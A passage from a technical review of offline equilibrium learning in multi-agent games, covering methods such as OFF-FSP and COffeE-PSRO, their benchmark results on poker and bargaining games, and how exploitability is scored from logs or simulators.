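An approximate equilibrium is then easy to find if the payoffs are known. Players switch strategies one at a time, and only when a switch gains them more than some ε > α. Each switch raises Φ by more than ε − α, and Φ is bounded, so the procedure must stop. If Φ lies between 0 and 1, with ε = 0.12 and α = 0.02, it stops after fewer than ten switches, and no player can then gain more than 0.12 by switching. In a general game, the same procedure can cycle.

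Chen and Zhang turn this idea into an offline method for one-step games, called OPMD (Offline Potential Mirror Descent). Each player's payoffs again come from least squares. In every round, all players move part of the way from their current strategy to the softmax best response. With a step size equal to η, the new strategy is the geometric mean of the two, rescaled to sum to 1. After T rounds, the learner picks one round at random and outputs the strategies from it. The players act independently, so this is a candidate for a Nash equilibrium and not just a CCE. The expected regularised gap is at most of order

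m^(3/2) / √T + m · α + m · η · exp(η(m − 1)) · C_ref · log|Q| / n

apart from logarithmic factors.

This approach uses no equilibrium oracle. For the first term to match the 1/n in the last term, T has to reach about n², or 100 million rounds for 10,000 records. The middle term does not shrink with more data or computing time, and with ten players and α = 0.01 it leaves a total gap of up to 0.1. Converting to the ordinary gap adds m · (log A)/η, as before.

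Chen and Zhang note that every finite game is an α-potential game for some α, and argue that their framework therefore bypasses PPAD-hardness. It does so only when α is small. In matching pennies, with a payoff of 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, each switch in the cycle described earlier gains the switching player 1. After four switches the players are back where they began, so Φ has returned to its starting value, but the switching players have gained 4 in total. At least one switch must therefore have a discrepancy of at least 1. This means α is at least 1, and the guarantee allows each player to gain as much as the entire payoff range by deviating. Matching pennies is easy to solve only because it is zero-sum, and a game that is not zero-sum and has a large α can still be hard.

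## How well do practical algorithms do on benchmark games?

On small poker, board and bargaining games, neural network methods usually find strategies closer to equilibrium than the recorded play. However, they have no guarantees at this scale, and researchers evaluate and often tune them by playing the real game, which an offline learner cannot do.

Two simple baselines are behavioural cloning, which copies the play in the log, and Offline Equilibrium Finding (OEF). In OEF, Li and colleagues train a neural network on the log to predict how the game responds to each action, then run a standard equilibrium solver in the predicted game. OEF works if the log covers the whole game. Otherwise, the solver may favour actions whose payoffs the network predicted from little or no data.

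### OFF-FSP: changing the opponent by reweighting the log

Chen and colleagues avoid the predicted game. Their method, OFF-FSP, adapts fictitious play, a procedure from 1951 in which each player repeatedly learns a best response to the average of the opponent's past strategies. In two-player zero-sum games these averages converge to a Nash equilibrium. Online, every round needs new games against the latest average. OFF-FSP keeps the old games and changes how often the learner sees each one, using the weight

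w = (chance that the new opponent makes the recorded opponent moves) / (chance that the logged opponent makes them)

The relevant moves are all the opponent's moves up to the learner's next turn. The learner's own moves and the cards dealt have the same probability in both cases, so these probabilities cancel.

Suppose both players in a rock-paper-scissors dataset play rock 60% of the time and paper and scissors 20% each. Behavior cloning copies this mix. Either player could then gain 0.4 a round by always playing paper, so the equilibrium gap, summed over both players, is 0.8. Single-agent learning makes both players always play paper, which raises the gap to 2 because scissors beats paper every time. OFF-FSP weights the rock records by 0.56 and the others by 1.67 to imitate an opponent who mixes evenly. Paper then has no advantage, and the players' average strategies settle near the even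 mix.

As with any importance sampling, the weights become extreme in long games, so a few records have almost all the total weight. OFF-FSP samples records in proportion to their weights instead of multiplying the training error by them. This makes training more stable, but it can't increase the number of distinct games in the dataset.

Any single-agent offline algorithm can learn the best responses. The default is CQL, which lowers the estimated value of actions that rarely appear in the log. The final strategy picks one of the stored best responses at random before each game.

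### How cautious should the learner be?

The 2024 version of the paper has two small tests that need opposite settings of CQL's penalty. In the first, the column player has an extra action, Rock2, that works exactly like rock. The log contains it once, in a winning round against scissors. Chen and colleagues found that without a penalty, the column player always chose Rock2, which loses every round to paper. With a penalty of 1, the player mixed rock, paper and scissors almost evenly.

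In the data for the second test, the column player always played rock, while the row player played rock half the time and paper the other half. This time the penalty of 1 kept the column player on rock, which loses every round to paper. Without the penalty, the column player split evenly between paper and scissors, and the best reply to that earns only 0.5 a round.

On Leduc poker, a game with six cards and two betting rounds, a penalty of 1 made the results worse, and using no penalty failed completely on the log with the fewest situations. A penalty of 0.1 avoided both problems. Chen and colleagues also solved the game restricted to the recorded actions, using counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard poker solver. For the logs with partial coverage, the resulting strategies were still highly exploitable in the full game, so playing only recorded actions is not a safe default, even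 with a near-perfect solver.

### Poker and board games

The final version of the paper tests OFF-FSP on Leduc poker (a larger form of three-card Kuhn poker) and Oshi Zumo (a board game in which players bid coins to push a wrestler off the board). Each log has 10,000 games. For each benchmark, five logs mix expert and random play in different proportions. Five more come from the successive strategies that an online solver produced as it approached an equilibrium, and are meant to resemble a population of people of different skill levels.

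OFF-FSP had the lowest equilibrium gap on most of these logs, and both versions of OEF failed on most. OFF-FSP clearly beat cloning when the recorded players were weak, and roughly matched it when they were experts. Chen and colleagues give these scores only as charts, so the exact size of the improvement is hard to state. More data helped more on a log of random play than on one from five fixed strategies, which would make sense if the second log kept repeating the same situations.

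### COffeE-PSRO: a game model that allows for doubt

Games of mixed motives, where the players' interests conflict only in part, need a different approach because fictitious play may not converge in them. Nguyen and Wellman build on policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which keeps a short list of strategies for each player. PSRO simulates every pairing on the list to fill in a payoff table, finds an equilibrium of the table, trains a best response to it and adds that response to the list. Their version, COffeE-PSRO, simulates the games in a model learned from the log, as OEF does, with three changes:

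1. **Measure the doubt.** Four neural networks learn to predict the game from the same log. The uncertainty ρ is the largest disagreement between any two of them about the rewards.
2. **Penalise it.** Each new strategy maximises the predicted reward minus λρ. In a fraction α of the training games, the opponent acts at random and the learner only tries to keep ρ low. This favours strategies whose possible replies the log covers, a rough counterpart of unilateral coverage. The fraction falls to zero over the first ten of 40 rounds.
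3. **Solve the table cautiously.** The solver, R2D, adjusts the probability of each listed strategy step by step. Like BCEL, it takes the highest estimate for a deviation and the lowest for staying put.

If two networks differ by 1 point about the final payoff, then with λ = 4 the strategy loses 4 points in training.

In the test game, two players divide five to seven items of three types. Each knows only their own values for the items. They take turns making offers for up to ten turns, and both get nothing if they don't agree. The rules for drawing items and values make the whole pool worth about 17 points to a player on average.

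The table gives the regret in the real game, summed over both players and averaged over ten runs. All three methods use R2D to choose the final strategies, but the two OEF methods use an ordinary solver during training. "OEF with cloning" mixes OEF's strategies with a strategy copied from the recorded play.

| Log | COffeE-PSRO | OEF | OEF with cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 games, random play | 3.98 | 4.88 | 3.79 |
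| 1,000 games, random play | 2.12 | 3.68 | 2.92 |
| 2,000 games, random play | 1.40 | 2.79 | 2.65 |
| 500 games, equilibrium play | 1.96 | 2.11 | 2.65 |
| 1,000 games, equilibrium play | 1.22 | 1.01 | 1.98 |
| 2,000 games, equilibrium play | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.82 |

COffeE-PSRO does best on four of the six logs and trails on the other two by margins that are small compared with the variation between runs. With four times as much data, its regret falls by a factor of about three, whereas an error proportional to 1/√n would halve. Both the penalty and the cautious solver contribute. On 2,000 random games, the penalty alone reaches 2.42, the solver alone reaches 1.93, and the two together reach 1.40.

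Cloning does worst on the logs of equilibrium play because the recorded players drew from five different equilibria. With general payoffs, a mixture of equilibria need not be an equilibrium, since players who choose separately can end up playing strategies from different equilibria.

Nguyen and Wellman also varied the settings on the log of 1,000 random games. With R2D, regret ranged from 2.12 (λ = 4, α = 0.2) to 3.75 (λ = 6, α = 0.2). Heavier penalties made the payoff table more accurate but didn't reliably lower regret, because the learner avoided some valuable strategies that the log barely covered. All three settings with λ = 6 gave higher regret than OEF with R2D and no penalty (3.25), so a wrong guess for λ could lose the whole benefit of the penalty. Nguyen and Wellman chose their settings by regret in the real game, but they tuned only on this log and kept the same settings for the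 other five.

### Scoring with the simulator that the learner was denied

Scoring a pair of strategies exactly requires finding each player's best response in the real game, which a computer can do if the game is small enough to search in full. *NashPG* (2025), which presents an online method, does this for Kuhn and Leduc poker with a routine from OpenSpiel, a public library of games. For larger games, it trains a new opponent against the fixed strategy and records how much that opponent wins.

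Training an opponent against a strategy gives only a lower bound on how exploitable the strategy is, so a weak strategy can look strong if training stops too early. *NashDreamer* (2026), also about an online method, trains ten opponents per seat for 3,000 steps each in a 13-card bidding game and in Battleship, and keeps the best result. According to the paper, such scores are comparable only between methods tested with the same opponent-training budget. Nguyen and Wellman's regrets are also estimated lower bounds. They train best responses in the real game to the strategies from the last 20 rounds and take the largest gain that any strategy on the combined list achieves.

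Researchers can use the simulator to score a finished strategy without harming the comparison, but not to choose the strategy. Li and colleagues tried different mixtures of OEF and cloning in the real game and reported the one with the lowest gap. Chen and colleagues object that this breaks the offline rule, and they removed the step from their main comparison. The same objection applies to picking a penalty by the exploitability it gives in the simulator, since a user with only the log could not do this.

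One of Chen and colleagues' experiments used a physical robot arm instead of a simulator. A person throws a ball at one of three baskets, and the arm tries to block it. The dataset has 200 throws, 50 with a skilled operator controlling the arm and 150 with the arm moving at random. Ten people then made 20 throws at each basket against each learned policy.

| Method | Blocked, worst basket | Blocked, average |
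|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 35% | 43% |
| CQL alone | 40% | 68% |
| OFF-FSP with CQL | 75% | 82% |

The worst basket approximates a best response, because a thrower who noticed the weakness would aim there. But this test includes only three fixed replies, and a practised thrower might find a better one, such as a faster throw. A 75% success rate over 20 throws also has a 95% confidence interval of about 53% to 89%.

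### Scoring from the data alone

*Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Abe and Kaneko, 2020) shows how to estimate exploitability from the log alone. The method combines a learned value function with importance weights, so that each partly corrects errors in the other, and searches for the deviation with the highest estimated value. The error falls as 1/√n, where n is the size of the log. However, this guarantee requires a bound on how much more likely any joint action is under a policy in the search than in the log. If the search covers all policies, the log must cover every joint action, which is a stronger requirement than unilateral coverage.

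Their experiments also show how quickly the problem gets harder. In one round of rock-paper-scissors, the typical error fell from 0.0036 with 250 games to about a billionth with 1,000. A two-round version, where the result of the first round decides the payoffs of the second, has 45 payoffs to learn instead of nine, and its error was still 4.3 after 1,000 games. The two errors are not on the same scale because the second round uses different payoff tables.

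A more cautious approach is to compute an upper bound on the gap and give no answer when the data are too sparse. Wang, Cao and Tang (2026) do this for one-step games in *Rank Without an Oracle*. They fit several payoff models of increasing complexity to half of the log. They use the other half to measure each model's errors on the joint actions that would arise if the players followed any candidate solution, or if one player deviated from it. The bound is the gap the model predicts plus these errors. It applies to an equal mixture of a CCE and the logged play.

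With three players and two actions each, the method gave an answer in 92% of the runs where the log contained every joint action, and returned no answer in the rest of those runs. Every bound it gave was correct whenever the error estimates behind it were correct. But the median bound was 0.27 and all payoffs lay between 0.22 and 0.78, so a typical bound allowed a player to gain almost half the payoff range by changing strategy. The true gap was typically about 28% of the bound. No run certified a gap of 0.05 or less, even though the logs had 20,000 to 320,000 records for a game with eight joint actions. Noisier payoffs raised the median bound to 0.40.

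Refusing is sometimes the only honest answer. Wang and colleagues give a pair of games that, like Cui and Du's, produce identical logs.

### How the experiments compare with the theorems

| | OFF-FSP | COffeE-PSRO |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs | Zero-sum | Mixed motives |
| Log | 10,000 games | 500 to 2,000 games |
| Coverage reported | Share of final positions in the log | None |
| Training | Up to 2 million updates (2024 Leduc tests) | 8 million steps |
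| Score | Exact gap in the real game | Estimated regret in the real game |
| Guarantee | None with partial coverage | None |

The theorems don't strictly apply to these games. Most of them assume that every player sees the whole state, while poker players hide their cards and the bargainers hide their values. Liu and colleagues extend the theory to private information, but only for a single step.

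Chen and colleagues also measure coverage differently from the theorems. They use the share of all final positions that appear in the log, whereas the unilateral coefficient C* counts only positions that can be reached when one player deviates from an equilibrium. If some of the logged play is fully random, every position has a positive probability of being recorded, so C* is finite. But 10,000 games can still miss many positions, which is why some theorems also require a minimum number of records. Leduc poker is small enough that a computer could find a near-equilibrium and calculate C* for it, which would connect the experiments directly to the theory.

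The logs are small compared with what the bounds require. The single-agent formula called for 20,000 episodes for only ten states and ten steps, at a target gap of 10% of the maximum reward. Leduc poker has 936 information states, which are the different states of knowledge a player can be in when it is time to act. The bargainers can choose from up to 36 divisions of the items per turn, so there are about 10^15 possible sequences of ten offers. Any success the methods have on such logs must come from structure that the worst-case bounds don't take into account, such as similarity between neighbouring situations, which a neural network can exploit.

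OFF-FSP's reweighting is exact only if the dataset covers the whole game and the recorded frequencies match the true probabilities. Fictitious play tolerates approximate best responses, but nobody has bounded the error of CQL's responses on a dataset that covers only part of the game. COffeE-PSRO's solver has no convergence guarantee even when the payoff table is exact, though Nguyen and Wellman note that solvers of its type usually reach approximate equilibria in practice. Like SOS-MD, both methods rely on regression and repeated play, but neither has a bound on the resulting gap.

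Both also reuse small logs heavily. In the 2024 Leduc tests, each of the 2 million updates drew 1,024 records, for a total of about 2 billion draws from 10,000 games. In the final version, the reweighting took about as long as the learning. COffeE-PSRO trains 40 strategies for 200,000 steps each on a log of at most 20,000 recorded moves.
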